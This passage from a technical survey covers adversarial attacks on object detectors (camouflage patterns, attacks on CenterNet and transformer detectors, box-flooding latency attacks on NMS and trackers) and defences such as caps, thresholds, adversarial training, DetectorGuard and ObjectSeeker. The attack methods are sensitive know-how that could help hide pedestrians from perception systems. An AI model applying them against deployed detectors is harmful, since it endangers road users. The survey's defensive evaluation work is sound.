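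In Universal Physical Camouflage, Huang and colleagues search for one pattern that works on every person who wears it. The search first attacks only the RPN, for up to 100 rounds, to reduce the number of good proposals. It then attacks the RPN, the classifier and the final adjustment of the boxes together. Like DAG, they work from a dense set of proposals because the detector may otherwise pick new ones. They report that the joint attack was stronger than an attack on the classifier alone, which makes sense because the joint attack leaves the classifier fewer usable proposals.

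They trained the pattern on 200 pictures of people, with random stretching to imitate how cloth deforms. For testing, they built 20 virtual scenes, each with 18 cameras and three levels of light, so they could compare every pattern under the same conditions across 1,080 views. They also lowered the confidence threshold from the default 0.8 to 0.5, which makes it harder for the attack to succeed.

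### Whether the proposal limit prevents flooding

A limit of 300 regions should make a two-stage detector much harder to flood with boxes than YOLOv5. The RPN's NMS always receives about 6,000 boxes, even for an ordinary image, so an attacker can't add more. If the GPU compares every pair of boxes before deleting any, this NMS step should take nearly the same time for every image.

The second NMS receives even fewer boxes. The classifier's scores for each region add up to 1 across all classes, including background, so at most three classes can exceed a threshold of 0.25, and 300 regions can produce at most 900 boxes. Even if none of these overlapped and the code compared boxes of different classes, NMS would need only 404,550 comparisons, compared with about 318 million for all of YOLOv5's candidates.

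This calculation depends on the detector's settings. A lower confidence threshold lets more classes through for each region, and a detector that passes on 3,000 regions, as in the dense version of DAG, has ten times as many to classify. These limits also don't explain why the SPONGE backdoor greatly slowed Faster R-CNN, so an integrator should measure the delay before relying on them.

The limit can also make the detector miss real objects. If an attacker creates 300 well-separated phantom regions that outrank the region containing a pedestrian, that region never reaches the classifier. The detector still finishes on time, so a test that measures only delay would not reveal the attack.

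### Whether attacks carry over to anchor-free detectors

CenterNet, a single-stage detector without anchors, produces a heatmap for each class, which is a grid of scores whose peaks mark the centres of objects. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection*, argue that attacks on anchor-based detectors can't be applied directly to such a detector. This is true of DAG, which needs a list of proposals that CenterNet doesn't have. But the problem of replacement boxes also arises with CenterNet.

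When Liao and colleagues attacked only the pixels that CenterNet had detected as object centres, mAP barely fell. Sometimes a neighbouring pixel was detected instead and produced almost the same box. In other cases, new peaks appeared in the upper and lower halves of a person, and CenterNet detected each half as a person. Nearly all the replacement pixels had scored just below the detection threshold before the attack. Liao and colleagues call these runner-up pixels and added them to the attack's targets by setting a second, lower threshold.

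The dense version of their attack, which includes the runner-up pixels, reduced CenterNet's mAP on PASCAL VOC from 67% to 7% with one backbone and from 77% to 5% with another. The lower threshold serves the same purpose as DAG's dense proposals. In both designs, a tester has to attack the boxes that could become detections as well as those that already are.

They also tested whether perturbations transfer between detector designs. DAG perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN reduced CenterNet's mAP only from 67% to 65%. This is weak evidence that such attacks don't transfer, because the altered images had been saved as JPEG files, and the compression weakened DAG even on Faster R-CNN, where mAP fell only from 71% to 60%.

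The claim looks even weaker when the losses are compared in relative terms. DAG reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP by 15% and the smaller CenterNet's by 3%, about a fifth as much. The dense attack generated on that CenterNet reduced its mAP by 85% and Faster R-CNN's by 14%, about a sixth as much. It also reduced the mAP of another CenterNet, with a deeper backbone, by only 14%, so it transferred poorly within one design as well as between designs.

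A sparse version of the attack, which changes few pixels, transferred much better. Adversarial images generated on CenterNet with the DLA34 backbone reduced that model's mAP from 77% to 41% and Faster R-CNN's from 71% to 44%. Liao and colleagues attribute DAG's weak transfer to its attacking one proposal at a time, but that can't be the explanation, because DAG's published formula sums over all the proposals that are still classified correctly.

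### Transformer detectors under attack

DETR and its relatives have no anchors, and most of them have no NMS. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, attacked twelve such models on COCO with a method called AFOG. It computes the altered image as

$$x_{adv} = \Pi\left(x + A \odot P\right)$$

where *P* is the perturbation, *A* is a map that strengthens or weakens it at each pixel, and Π keeps the result within the budget, here 0.031 or about eight levels. AFOG updates both *P* and *A* over ten steps to make the original boxes and classes wrong. The map borrows the idea of attention from transformers but belongs to the attack, so AFOG also works on detectors without attention. The map improved the attack by 15% on average over the same method without it, so most of the damage comes from ordinary gradient steps.

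The basic AFOG attack reduced the mAP of DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone from 42.1% to 4.1%. It did less damage to DETA, a transformer detector that brings NMS back, reducing its mAP from 62.9% to 25.6%. But when Yahn and colleagues used a variant that treats "no objects" as the correct output, DETA fell to 3.7%. A third variant creates false objects by treating the detector's low-scoring boxes as correct. It reduced AlignDETR from 51.4% to 1.4%, which the paper headlines as a 37.8-fold drop, whereas the basic attack reduced it to 18.1%.

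Under the most damaging attack variant for each model, none of the twelve kept an mAP above 5.1%. DETA and AlignDETR therefore appeared robust because of the choice of attack. A tester who compared designs using a single attack objective could easily have picked one of them as the safest.

The same method also worked on older designs. On PASCAL VOC, AFOG reduced YOLOv3 from 83.4% to 2.3%, SSD from 76.1% to 0.5% and Faster R-CNN from 67.4% to 2.4%. (The text of the paper gives slightly different values from its table for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.)

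Yahn and colleagues also claim an improvement of 82.7% over the next strongest attack on a detector with a Swin backbone. This mainly shows the value of access to the target, because AFOG has the target's gradients, whereas other researchers had computed the competing perturbation on a different model. In the same table, DETR kept mAPs of 28.6% and 24.7% under transferred DAG and RAP perturbations, so these older attacks did some damage to a design with neither proposals nor NMS.

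AFOG most often failed on the main subject of a picture, such as a person in the foreground, so the detector can still find that subject even when the attack has ruined many other detections.

### NMS-free detectors and the tracker behind them

Without NMS, extra boxes no longer slow the detector, but a tracker that uses its output still has to process them. In the TrackFlood paper, Gu and colleagues tested this with YOLOv10-n, YOLO26-n and RT-DETR-l on a Jetson AGX Orin, using driving videos from the KITTI dataset. For each detector, they trained a universal perturbation to raise as many scores as possible above 0.25 and to spread the boxes over the image, because phantom boxes in one place may merge into a single track.

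The detector's running time stayed between 0.99 and 1.01 times its normal value at every perturbation strength, and only the tracker slowed. In one test with YOLOv10-n, detections rose from 5.9 to 14.2 per frame and tracks from 2.3 to 9.1, so the tracker had roughly nine times as many pairs to compare. The tracker's time rose by much less, from 2.26 to 3.60 ms, presumably because fixed overhead accounts for most of the time when there are so few objects.

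At a budget of 8/255 with the common tracker ByteTrack, total detection and tracking time rose to 1.47 times normal for YOLOv10-n, 1.18 times for YOLO26-n and 1.09 times for RT-DETR-l. No frame missed the 33 ms deadline. With OC-SORT, which spends more of its time on matching, the total for YOLOv10-n rose to 2.11 times normal, again with no missed deadlines.

The largest slowdowns come from a budget of 32/255, which changes colour values by up to an eighth of their range and is much easier to see. At that budget, YOLOv10-n with OC-SORT took 13.54 times as long and missed every deadline. With ByteTrack, it took 6.90 times as long and missed 62% of deadlines. Gu and colleagues call this a stress test, and the 13.54-fold slowdown doesn't represent an inconspicuous attack.

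These ratios don't show which detector is safer in a car. At 32/255 with ByteTrack, YOLO26-n took 3.10 times as long as normal but missed no deadlines, whereas RT-DETR-l took only 1.90 times as long but missed 26% of them. RT-DETR-l is a larger model that uses more of the 33 ms before the tracker starts.

The ranking of RT-DETR-l and YOLO26-n also reversed in a separate test at 8/255, which used the same frames but different perturbations. RT-DETR-l took 1.22 times as long as normal and YOLO26-n 1.11 times. One perturbation raised RT-DETR-l's detections from 22.8 to 65.4 per frame, and the other only to 36.8. Gu and colleagues conclude that the number of detections an attack produces matters more than the type of detector, and their results support this.

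RT-DETR's 300 slots offered little protection, since even 65 detections were enough to slow the tracker. The strongest flood on YOLOv10-n averaged 238 detections per frame, so a cap of 300 detections would rarely have taken effect there either. A lower cap before the tracker can help, but it also discards some real detections.

The effects could be smaller or larger in practice. Many phantom boxes belonged to classes such as chairs and umbrellas, which a driving system might discard before tracking. The training and test frames also came from one pool of recordings, and on four separate videos the average slowdown with ByteTrack was smaller, between 1.05 and 1.29 times. But a system that runs the detector and tracker in parallel could lose more speed than these totals indicate once the tracker becomes the slower of the two.

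### The backbone as a confounder

Detectors with different designs often have different backbones as well, so a difference in robustness may come from the backbone rather than from proposals or NMS. In RAP, the perturbation that reduced Faster R-CNN with VGG16 to 5.1% only reduced the ResNet-50 version from 59.5% to 47.9%, even though both models have the same two-stage design.

The transfer tests by Xie and colleagues separate the two factors more clearly. They attacked a Faster R-CNN with a VGG backbone using perturbations from two other networks. Perturbations from a Faster R-CNN with a ZFNet backbone reduced mAP from 68.9% to 66.6%. The second network labels every pixel instead of detecting objects, but it has the same VGG backbone as the target, and its perturbations reduced mAP to 56.3%.

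The most direct comparison is in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* by Li, Chen and Hu (2023), who put the same backbone into the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the single-stage, anchor-free FCOS and the NMS-free DN-DETR. All three had an mAP of 61–62% on clean COCO images at an IoU of 0.5. An attack on their class scores with a perturbation budget of 4/255 reduced this to 0.1%, 1.4% and 0.2% respectively.

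Li and colleagues then trained the detectors on altered images, starting from a ResNet-50 that had already been adversarially trained as an image classifier. Under the same attack, Faster R-CNN now kept 25.5%, FCOS 25.2% and DN-DETR 27.7%. With a newer backbone, ConvNeXt-T, the values rose to 32.4%, 31.7% and 32.0%. Changing the backbone added between four and seven points, while the three designs differed by less than three points with ResNet-50 and less than one with ConvNeXt-T.

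Starting from an ordinary ResNet-50 and training only the detector on altered images gave 18.6%, 17.7% and 18.4%. The designs were again almost equal, and all did clearly worse than with the adversarially trained backbone. Robustness reduced accuracy on clean images, where Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 62.2% to 49.3% with the robust ResNet-50 and to 55.4% with ConvNeXt-T.

The backbone also affected transfer, though less than the older studies suggest. Perturbations from the other two ResNet-50 detectors reduced the mAP of DN-DETR with ResNet-50 to about 34%, and those from ConvNeXt-T detectors reduced it to 35–36%. All of these models were adversarially trained, which may explain the small gap.

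### Whether any design is safer

No design is clearly safer against attacks that hide objects. Ordinary detectors of every kind fell close to zero mAP when the attacker had access to their gradients, and the patches in the tests described earlier hid people from YOLO26s and RT-DETRv2 as well as YOLO11s. Those two failed less often than YOLO11s, but the models differ in more than their use of NMS. A robust backbone would probably protect against these attacks better than a different way of filtering boxes.

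The design does affect delay. An NMS-free detector takes the same time for every image, which is an advantage on a small device with a tight deadline, provided that the later stages can cope with extra boxes. Among the designs with NMS, YOLOv5 is the most exposed because it can send the most boxes to NMS. Faster R-CNN limits the number of boxes at both stages, but it is slower to begin with.

Removing NMS eliminates the suppression rule that Daedalus exploits, but a detector without NMS can still output duplicates. If a perturbation makes it assign high scores to two boxes for the same object, no later step deletes the extra box.

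The evidence on backdoors is mixed. The attack that teaches a network to treat a trigger as background needed far more altered images on Faster R-CNN and DETR than on YOLO, but other backdoors succeeded on every design. A two-stage detector at least lets an inspector compare its two stages.

Someone choosing between two detectors should test them with the same backbone and similar model sizes where possible, and judge each by the attack that damages it most. If the backbones differ, the result still shows which model is more robust, but not that the detector design is the reason.

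## Setting thresholds and caps as a defence

A detector's filter settings are the easiest thing to change once a team has chosen the detector, because new values take effect without retraining. But a value that protects against one attack can make another more effective, and anyone who downloads the same software can read its default values.

### Choosing the confidence threshold

A low confidence threshold makes objects harder to hide, as the tests for hidden objects showed. It also helps when there is no attack, since partly hidden objects tend to get lower scores than fully visible ones. But every box that passes the threshold goes on to NMS, so a low threshold also lets in more phantom boxes. The invented counts below are for a street image with 20 fully visible and 10 partly hidden people.

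| | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible people found | 20 | 19 |
| Partly hidden people found | 8 | 3 |
| Boxes entering NMS, clean image | 240 | 130 |
| Boxes entering NMS, flooded image | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Boxes entering NMS, flood recomputed for this threshold | 9,000 | 8,500 |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 makes the detector miss six more people, but it lowers the maximum number of NMS comparisons for the flooded image from 40 million to 18 million. An attacker who learns the new threshold can undo most of this saving. The threshold is an input to the Phantom Sponges loss, so the attacker can recompute the perturbation for 0.50. In the last row, the maximum is back up to 36 million comparisons, and the detector still misses the six people.

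In the TrackFlood paper, Gu and colleagues cite a finding from SlowTrack, an attack on trackers, that raising the threshold lowers recall on clean images without stopping the attack. They did not test threshold changes themselves.

A confidence threshold also doesn't limit the work of non-maximum suppression, because all 8,400 candidates of a YOLOv8 model could in principle score above 0.50. A team can therefore choose the threshold based on recall and false alarms on real footage, and use a cap to limit the work.

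### Where a cap has to act

In the five-box example, four boxes pass the confidence threshold of 0.25. The table shows how an admission cap (on boxes entering NMS) and an emission cap (on boxes leaving it) affect code that handles the boxes one at a time.

| Setting | Boxes entering NMS | Comparisons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 4 | 3 | A, D |
| Admission cap of 3 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Emission cap of 1 | 4 | 3 | A |

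Both caps lose D, but only the admission cap saves work. An admission cap also has to be much larger than the expected number of objects. In this example, the image contains two objects, but a cap of 3 is too low because B and C, which are duplicates of A, outrank D.

The `max_nms` setting in the Ultralytics code caps the number of boxes that enter NMS, but its default of 30,000 is too high to have any effect on YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 at the usual image size. Lowering it to 1,000 would limit NMS to 499,500 comparisons, whereas comparing all candidates takes about 35 million for YOLOv8 and 318 million for YOLOv5. The code would still have to sort the boxes to find the best 1,000, but sorting takes far less work than comparing every pair.

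An emission cap, such as `max_det`, could also save work if NMS stopped once it had kept enough boxes. Greedy NMS keeps boxes in order of score, so the first 300 it keeps are the same 300 that a cap of 300 would select at the end. For 25,200 boxes that don't overlap, stopping there would take about 7.5 million comparisons instead of 318 million. However, Gu and colleagues point out in their survey of latency attacks that the NMS routine Ultralytics uses processes all the boxes before applying the cap.

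The time limit in the Ultralytics code is a weak substitute, since a 30-frame-per-second camera delivers about 60 frames before the limit expires. With one image per batch, as in most live video, the limit cannot shorten processing at all, because the code checks it only between images.

### EVADE's three defences

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, the study that introduced EVADE, Gu and colleagues also tested three defences: reducing `max_det` from 300 to 10, using the diffusion-based method PDM-Pure to remove perturbations from the image, and JPEG compression. According to the abstract, all three mitigated the attacks. Without a defence, YOLOv8n returned between 152 and 300 boxes after NMS across the study's four attacks.

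| Defence | Boxes after NMS, YOLOv8n | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| `max_det` of 10 | 6–8 | 5 on clean images with the same cap, 6 without it |
| PDM-Pure | 5 | 4–5 on YOLOv8x and YOLOv12n |
| JPEG compression | normal for three attacks, 55 for Overload | 64 under Daedalus on YOLOv12n |

The first row is not evidence about speed, because `max_det` doesn't change how many boxes enter NMS, which is the main factor in Chen and colleagues' timing formula. With a cap of 10, the count could not have exceeded 10 however long NMS ran. The figures are also hard to reconcile, because an image that gives 300 boxes under the higher cap should give exactly 10 under the lower one, not 6 to 8. Either the two runs differed in more than the cap, or the study summarised the counts in a way the survey doesn't explain.

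The result shows that capping the number of detections a detector outputs protects later stages, such as a tracker. EVADE's cap of 10 suits the COCO images in the test, but would discard real detections on a busy street. The default cap of 300 did not neutralise the attacks, though it is far stricter than the 30,000 used in the attacks' original evaluations.

PDM-Pure and JPEG compression change the image before the network sees it, so they probably reduce how many boxes enter NMS. The study didn't measure this, and cleaning an image also takes time. ODPure, the backdoor defence described earlier, takes about a third of a second to restore each copy of an image with its diffusion model, which is longer than most delays that NMS attacks cause. JPEG compression is much faster, and many cameras already apply it.

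Schoof and colleagues tested a defence that resizes each incoming image. It cut NMS time by 90.18% on an attacked YOLOv5-large model.

None of EVADE's tests involved an attacker who plans for the cleaning step. Gu and colleagues describe such a test on a different kind of system, in which a small device sends images to the cloud when it is unsure of its answer, and the attacker tries to overload the cloud. Twelve simple defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, all failed once the attacker took them into account, and the device again sent at least 99.8% of the attacked images.

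### What a cap discards

A cap doesn't have to recognise an attack, so an attacker can't evade it by making an image look normal. The drawback is that it keeps the highest-scoring boxes, whether or not they are real. Suppose an attack adds three phantom boxes to the five-box example, away from both objects, with scores of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93. The result depends on the admission cap:

| Admission cap | Boxes entering NMS | Real objects reported |
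|---|---|---|
| 3 | three phantoms | none |
| 4 | three phantoms, A | the one under A |
| 6 | three phantoms, A, B, C | the one under A |
| 7 | three phantoms, A, B, C, D | both |

A cap of 3 lets an attack hide both objects when it would otherwise only cause a delay. A lower cap also makes hiding objects easier, because the attacker needs fewer phantom boxes to fill it.

The risk of phantom boxes displacing real ones depends on the attack. Phantom Sponges stops rewarding a box once it passes the confidence threshold of 0.25, so many of its phantom boxes may score only slightly above that, below most real detections. Overload and Daedalus push scores as high as they can, which makes displacement more likely. Nobody seems to have compared the attacks on this risk.

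In the TrackFlood paper, Gu and colleagues measured how much a cap degrades performance on clean images. They placed it between an NMS-free detector and the tracker, where it is both an emission cap for the detector and an admission cap for the tracker. One version limits the whole frame to *K* boxes. Another divides the frame into a grid and admits at most three boxes from each region, so that phantom boxes in the sky can't displace the box around a pedestrian on the pavement. The table gives the results on a Jetson AGX Orin with ByteTrack and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last column is the total detection and tracking time under attack, relative to normal.

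| Detector | Cap | Clean detections per frame | Share kept | Time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-l | none | 22.8 | 100% | 1.08 |
| RT-DETR-l | 40 | 22.1 | 97% | 1.07 |
| RT-DETR-l | 20 | 16.0 | 70% | 1.06 |
| RT-DETR-l | 10 | 9.6 | 42% | 1.01 |
| RT-DETR-l | 3 per region | 7.4 | 33% | 1.04 |
| YOLO26-n | none | 6.0 | 100% | 1.17 |
| YOLO26-n | 15 | 6.0 | 100% | 1.16 |
| YOLO26-n | 10 | 5.7 | 95% | 1.10 |
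| YOLO26-n | 5 | 4.0 | 67% | 1.03 |
| YOLO26-n | 3 per region | 5.3 | 88% | 1.09 |

For RT-DETR-l, the cap of 10 removes a 7% slowdown but also more than half the clean detections. This is a poor trade-off, because no frame missed its 33 ms deadline even without a cap. Many frames did miss it at a perturbation budget of 32/255, which makes the attack much more visible, but Gu and colleagues did not test the caps at that budget.

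On RT-DETR-l, the regional cap kept fewer clean detections and left more delay than the cap of 10. Real objects in a street scene cluster together, so a limit per region removes many of them, while phantom boxes spread over the frame can fill the unused places in other regions.

The share kept was measured on clean frames, where no phantom boxes take up places. Gu and colleagues did not report recall under attack. They note that an attacker who knew *K* could try to give phantom boxes higher scores than the real ones, but they did not test this.

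A cap per frame also doesn't stop tracks from piling up. ByteTrack keeps an unmatched track for 30 frames in these tests, so ten new phantom boxes per frame could build up to about 300 tracks. TrackShield, which the survey by Gu and colleagues describes, therefore puts its caps inside the tracker, before each of the three steps that match detections to tracks. Under the SlowTrack attack, the caps alone reduced tracking time from 139.90 to 12.62 ms. With further rules that delete likely phantom tracks, tracking time fell to 6.27 ms, and the rate of missed 50 ms deadlines fell from 100% to 0.7%.

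These rules need careful tuning. On clean video, the tracking accuracy score fell from 57.19 by about one point at a cautious setting and to 14.70 at the most aggressive one. TrackShield also doesn't protect work outside its caps. In a tracker that recognises objects by their appearance, the recognition step ran before the caps and took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking.

The survey found no equivalent measurement of NMS time under attack across a range of admission caps. The argument for lowering `max_nms` therefore rests on how the algorithm works and on timings with synthetic boxes.

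### Constant-time NMS

Constant-time NMS is meant to take the same time for every image. One way to build it is to pad the list of boxes to a fixed length with dummies and run every comparison, whether or not it is needed. Phantom boxes then can't cause extra delay, and an attacker can no longer infer from response times how many boxes passed the threshold. Gu and colleagues report that Biton and colleagues explored constant-time NMS to close this timing leak.

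The drawback is that every image takes as long as the worst one. Without an admission cap, YOLOv8 would need about 35 million comparisons even for an empty road. A cap of 1,000 would reduce this to 499,500, but could again discard real boxes. The running time would still vary a little with memory access and other programs on the device, and the time taken by later stages, such as the tracker, would still depend on the image.

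Constant-time NMS is most useful where response times could help an attacker, such as on a server that accepts images from strangers. If the only concern is meeting a deadline, an admission cap gives the same upper limit on processing time without slowing down ordinary images.

### Training against phantom boxes

Underload, the training method in *Can't Slow Me Down* that gave some protection against Daedalus, perturbs the background of each training image to raise the objectness loss, and trains the network to give the correct output anyway. It targets the background because latency attacks create phantom boxes there first, with weaker perturbations than they need on objects. A mask keeps most of the perturbation off the objects, which helps preserve accuracy on clean images.

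In timing tests on PASCAL VOC with a Jetson Orin NX, this raised the rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second, cutting the time per image from about 77 to 23 ms. The next table adds COCO and BDD, a collection of driving images, and gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 before and after the training.

| Detector | Data | Clean, before | Clean, after | Overload, before | Overload, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
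| YOLOv5s | VOC | 73.3% | 68.9% | 4.5% | 53.3% |
| YOLOv5s | COCO | 51.3% | 43.6% | 7.9% | 36.7% |
| YOLOv5s | BDD | 50.7% | 34.6% | 4.7% | 26.5% |
| YOLOv8s | VOC | 82.5% | 72.6% | 7.7% | 66.5% |
| YOLOv8s | COCO | 57.7% | 45.7% | 20.1% | 42.0% |
| YOLOv8s | BDD | 53.4% | 39.3% | 5.7% | 36.0% |

The 4.4-point drop for YOLOv5s on VOC, which the paper emphasises, is the smallest loss in the table. On driving images, where delays matter most, the same detector loses 16.1 points, almost a third of its clean mAP. The paper's method also loses nearly all of its advantage there over two older methods of adversarial training, which reach 34.0% and 33.8% on clean images.

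The paper argues against hard limits on the number of boxes because a high limit lets phantom boxes through and a low one rejects real objects in crowds. Both problems are real, but Underload lowers accuracy on every image, whereas a cap affects only images with more boxes than it allows. Training also doesn't guarantee protection, since a stronger perturbation may still make the detector produce too many boxes. Training and a cap work well together, because a network that produces fewer phantom boxes leaves more of the cap for real ones.

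### Choosing the settings

The deadline sets the highest admission cap that a system can afford. *Can't Slow Me Down* models NMS time as one part that grows with the square of the number of boxes *n*, for the comparisons, and one that grows in proportion to *n*, for copying data. If *t* is the time left for NMS, and *a* and *b* are constants measured on the device, then

$$a n^2 + b n \le t \quad \text{and so} \quad n \le \frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 4at}}{2a}$$

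The paper prints a different solution, which leaves out the first *b* and has a minus sign under the root. This must be a mistake, because it would allow fewer boxes when more time is available.

In an invented example, the deadline is 33 ms, everything except NMS takes 21 ms and the safety margin is 4 ms, which leaves *t* = 8 ms for NMS. If *a* is 0.0000001 ms and *b* is 0.0002 ms, the limit is 8,000 boxes. The formula as printed would require the square root of a negative number here. YOLOv5 could produce about three times as many boxes as the limit allows, while YOLOv8 could exceed it by only 400.

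A team can then choose its settings in this order:

1. **Set the requirements.** Write down the deadline for the whole system and the lowest acceptable recall, with a separate figure for partly hidden objects.
2. **Choose the confidence threshold.** Find the thresholds that meet the recall requirement on clean footage from the place of deployment. Take the lowest one with a tolerable number of false detections, because it makes objects hardest to hide.
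3. **Find the highest affordable admission cap.** Time NMS on synthetic boxes on the deployed device, fit *a* and *b*, and calculate the limit. Confirm it by timing NMS with that many boxes.
4. **Find the lowest usable admission cap.** Run the busiest clean images with smaller and smaller caps until recall falls below the requirement.
5. **Set `max_nms`.** If the affordable cap is higher than the lowest usable one, use the affordable one, since a larger cap takes more phantom boxes to fill. If it is lower, the system needs faster hardware, smaller images or another detector.
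6. **Set `max_det`.** Base it on the busiest clean scenes and on the number of detections that the tracker can process in time, including tracks left over from earlier frames.
7. **Log every time a cap takes effect.** On a quiet road this is a sign of an attack or a fault, and the system should not treat the shortened list as complete.

The team then has to repeat the earlier tests with perturbations computed for the new settings, because perturbations computed for the old ones can make almost any change look effective.

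| Defence | Aim of an attacker who knows it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | real boxes just below it, or phantom boxes just above it | recall and boxes entering NMS |
| Admission cap | enough high-scoring phantom boxes to fill it | recall on the same images with and without the cap |
| Emission cap | separate phantom boxes that outrank the real ones | recall and tracker time over many frames |
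| Adversarial training | a flood computed on the retrained network | boxes entering NMS and recall |
| Image cleaning | a perturbation that survives the cleaning | boxes entering NMS and total time |

Processing time and recall have to be measured in the same run, because a defence can meet the deadline by discarding objects the system is meant to detect. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes an extreme case in a pipeline of several models. Under the AESOP attack, standard defences such as limited buffers forced the operator to choose between a collapse in throughput and the loss of 96.7% of the data.

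## Checking and certifying boxes after the network

Caps and thresholds can't recover an object whose boxes all score too low. Some defences try to do so without changing the trained detector. They compare the detector's boxes with a second source of evidence, or run the detector on many altered copies of the image and combine the results.

The strongest of these defences come with a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated limit can hide a particular object. Certified recall is the share of labelled objects in a test set that have such a proof. An object without one may still be safe, so certified recall is a lower bound on the share of objects that no attack within the limit can hide.

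### DetectorGuard

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, run a second network beside the detector and raise an alarm when it finds an object that no box accounts for. The method has five steps:

1. Run the ordinary detector and save its boxes.
2. Run the second network, which computes a 48 by 48 grid of features. Each feature depends on a region only 33 pixels wide.
3. Classify overlapping windows of 8 by 8 features, counting negative class scores as zero. Mark every grid position where the total for some object class exceeds a threshold.
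4. Erase the marks inside each of the detector's boxes.
5. Raise an alarm if a dense cluster of marks remains. Otherwise output the detector's boxes.

Suppose a patch in the five-box example pushes A, B and C below the confidence threshold. The box around D erases the marks on its own object, but the marks on the object under A remain and trigger the alarm.

The small regions make a proof possible because they limit how many features a patch can change. A square patch *p* pixels wide can change at most ⌈(*p* + *r* − 1)/*s*⌉ features along each axis, where *r* is the width of a region and *s* the spacing between features. With a spacing of eight pixels, a 32-pixel patch can change at most 64 of the 2,304 features, in an 8-by-8 block. Negative scores count as zero, so an attacker can do no worse than reduce a changed feature's score to zero. To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal set the affected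 scores to zero for every possible patch position and check that a cluster of marks always remains. Certification also requires the detector to find the object in the clean image.

An object 100 pixels square covers about 156 features, so a patch leaves many of them unchanged. An object 60 pixels square covers only about 56, and a well-placed patch can change them all.

The next table gives the results with YOLOv4 and a 32-pixel patch on a 416-pixel image (224 by 740 for KITTI). Xiang and Mittal measured certified recall at confidence thresholds where YOLOv4 detects 80% of the objects in clean images (60% for COCO).

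| Data | Average precision, YOLOv4 alone | With DetectorGuard | Clean images with a false alarm | Certified recall, patch far away | Patch close | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 92.9% | 92.4% | 4.0% | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| COCO | 73.6% | 73.4% | 1.6% | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| KITTI | 93.1% | 92.4% | 1.7% | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |

DetectorGuard hardly lowers clean accuracy, because it keeps the detector's box when the second network misses an object. But the second network is weak, which limits certified recall. Even with a simulated detector that makes no mistakes on clean images, certified recall on VOC was only 28.6%, 20.7% and 8.3%.

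False alarms matter on video, although Xiang and Mittal call the loss in clean performance negligible. At 30 frames per second, a rate of 1.7% means one false alarm every two seconds on average. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, later measured a rate of only 0.2% on KITTI with another detector, or one false alarm every 17 seconds at the same frame rate. A car that returned control to its driver at each alarm would be unusable at either rate.

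The second network took 48.5 ms per VOC image and YOLOv4 took 54.0 ms. On two GPUs they can run side by side, for a total of 54.2 ms. On one GPU the total is about 103 ms.

### ObjectSeeker

ObjectSeeker gives boxes instead of an alarm. Xiang and colleagues blank out parts of the image, so that at least some copies no longer contain the patch, and run the unchanged detector on every copy:

1. Draw 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, make one copy with everything on one side blanked out and another with the other side blanked out, 120 copies in all.
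2. Run the detector on the original image and on every copy.
3. Discard a box from a copy if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the original image.
4. Group the remaining boxes of each class if one lies almost entirely inside another, and replace each group with one box that encloses it.
5. Output these boxes together with those from the original image.

On a clean image, step 3 removes most of the extra boxes. If a patch hides an object in the original image, the detector finds no box for that object there, so step 3 keeps the extra boxes and they become the detection. The defender doesn't need to know the patch's size, shape or position, because for any line that misses the patch, there is a copy of the image without the patch.

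An attacker can still control the boxes from the original image and from copies where the patch remains visible. The proof therefore needs a box that survives whatever those other boxes are. If $b_m$ is a box from a copy without the patch, $b_{gt}$ the labelled box and τ the limit of 60% from step 3, the output is certain to cover more than a share *T* of the object when

$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b_{gt}|}{|b_{gt}|} > T$$

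The bars stand for area, and $b_m \setminus b_{gt}$ is the part of $b_m$ outside the object. To certify the object, Xiang and colleagues have to find such a box for every possible patch position.

Suppose the object fills A's original box, a patch covers part of its right side, and one copy blanks out everything to the right of *x* = 150. The detector still finds the left half, a box of 5,000 square pixels that lies entirely on the object. The formula gives 0.6 × 5,000 / 10,000 = 0.30. If an attacker adds a false box to remove this one, the false box must cover more than 30% of the object, so the object can't disappear completely.

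The main results use *T* = 0, so any overlap with a box of the correct class counts. They assume one square patch that covers 1% of the image.

| Detector and data | Average precision, detector alone | With ObjectSeeker | Certified recall, patch far away | Patch close | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, VOC | 94.3% | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| YOLOR, COCO | 70.3% | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
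| YOLOR, KITTI | 93.2% | 92.9% | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| Mask R-CNN, VOC | 93.9% | 92.6% | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| Mask R-CNN, COCO | 69.6% | 68.9% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

With the same patch and YOLOR on VOC, DetectorGuard reached 32.7%, 25.1% and 12.0%, but it did not certify the class. These figures are higher than those in DetectorGuard's own paper even though the patch is larger, so results from the two papers are not directly comparable.

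The last column applies to an attacker who can choose any position, including a person who wears a printed patch. On a 640-pixel image, a 1% patch is 64 pixels square. If it sits in the middle of an object 100 pixels wide, every copy without the patch shows at most an 18-pixel strip of the object, and the detector has to recognise the object from that strip. Almost half the objects in COCO are smaller than the patch, so it can cover them completely.

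Requiring a larger overlap reduces these figures sharply. Averaged over values of *T* from 0 to 1, certified recall for YOLOR on VOC falls to 34.5% for distant patches, 25.7% for close ones and 4.35% for patches on the object. Even a high *T* doesn't guarantee that a box locates the object accurately, because a box around the whole image fully covers every object. An attacker could create such a box in the original image, and step 3 would then discard the accurate boxes of that class inside it. A variant that certifies an IoU above 0.5 rules this out. It reached 48.3% on VOC and 37.8% on COCO with YOLOR, but only for distant patches.

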